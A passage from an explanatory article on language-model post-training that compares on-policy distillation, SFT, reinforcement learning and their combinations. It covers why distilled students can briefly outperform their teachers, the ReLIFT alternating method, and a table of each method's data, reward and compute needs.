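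The researchers explain this with a task that requires two correct decisions. Suppose the teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 69% of attempts. The student gets one right 99% of the time and the other only 10% of the time, so it succeeds in about 10%. If training quickly raises the weak decision to 83%, the student can briefly succeed in about 82% of attempts. Further imitation then pulls its strong decision down to 83% too, and its success rate falls to the teacher's 69%.

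The ALFWorld results fit this account. At their peak, the students solved 57% of the tasks the teachers usually failed and more than 93% of the tasks the teachers usually solved. Most of the later losses were on tasks where the teacher was unreliable. Zhong and colleagues therefore ignored the teacher when it disagreed with an action from a successful attempt, and limited how far the probability of such actions could fall. These changes improved final success by up to 15.2 points over ordinary distillation. They also reintroduced a reward from outside the teacher, because the method depends on identifying which attempts succeeded.

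Both ceilings therefore depend on the setting. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly only matches it, but a student can do better if it starts with strengths of its own, if training stops at the right time, or if another reward signals when to depart from the teacher.

### Alternating between the two methods

Developers can use both methods in the same training run. ReLIFT, a method from 2025, uses reinforcement learning for most problems and collects those on which every rollout fails. It obtains good worked solutions to these problems and fine-tunes the model on them between stretches of reinforcement learning. Its developers found that reinforcement learning was better for problems within the model's ability and SFT for problems beyond it.

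This division makes sense because SFT lets the model learn from solutions it would never have written. The division also limits how much the model copies, which reduces the cost of collecting solutions. But the model may learn the wording of a solution without learning how to find one, as seems to have happened with SFT on the human solutions from POPE. Methods that supply only part of a solution, including those of Chang and colleagues, reduce that risk by making the model write the rest.

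The choice between all these methods depends mostly on what a developer already has.

| Method | Data needed | Reward needed | Computation | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on examples | Good example answers | None | Low | Teaching a format or a skill the model lacks |
| Filtered SFT | Prompts the model sometimes solves | A verifier or other filter | Moderate, mostly for sampling | A simple first improvement without a full reinforcement learning system |
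| DPO | Pairs of answers with a preferred one | None beyond the preferences | Low | A fixed set of comparisons and a small budget |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Comparisons and many more prompts | A reward model, ideally updated during training | High | Writing that is easier to judge than to produce |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Problems the model solves some of the time | A reliable automatic check | High, especially for long answers | Mathematics, programming and other checkable tasks |
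| On-policy distillation | Prompts and a better model's token probabilities | None, though a check of success can help | Moderate if the teacher already exists | Passing on skills to a smaller model, or combining several specialists |
| Alternating reinforcement learning and SFT | Problems of mixed difficulty, with solutions to the hardest | A reliable automatic check | High | Problems on which every rollout fails |
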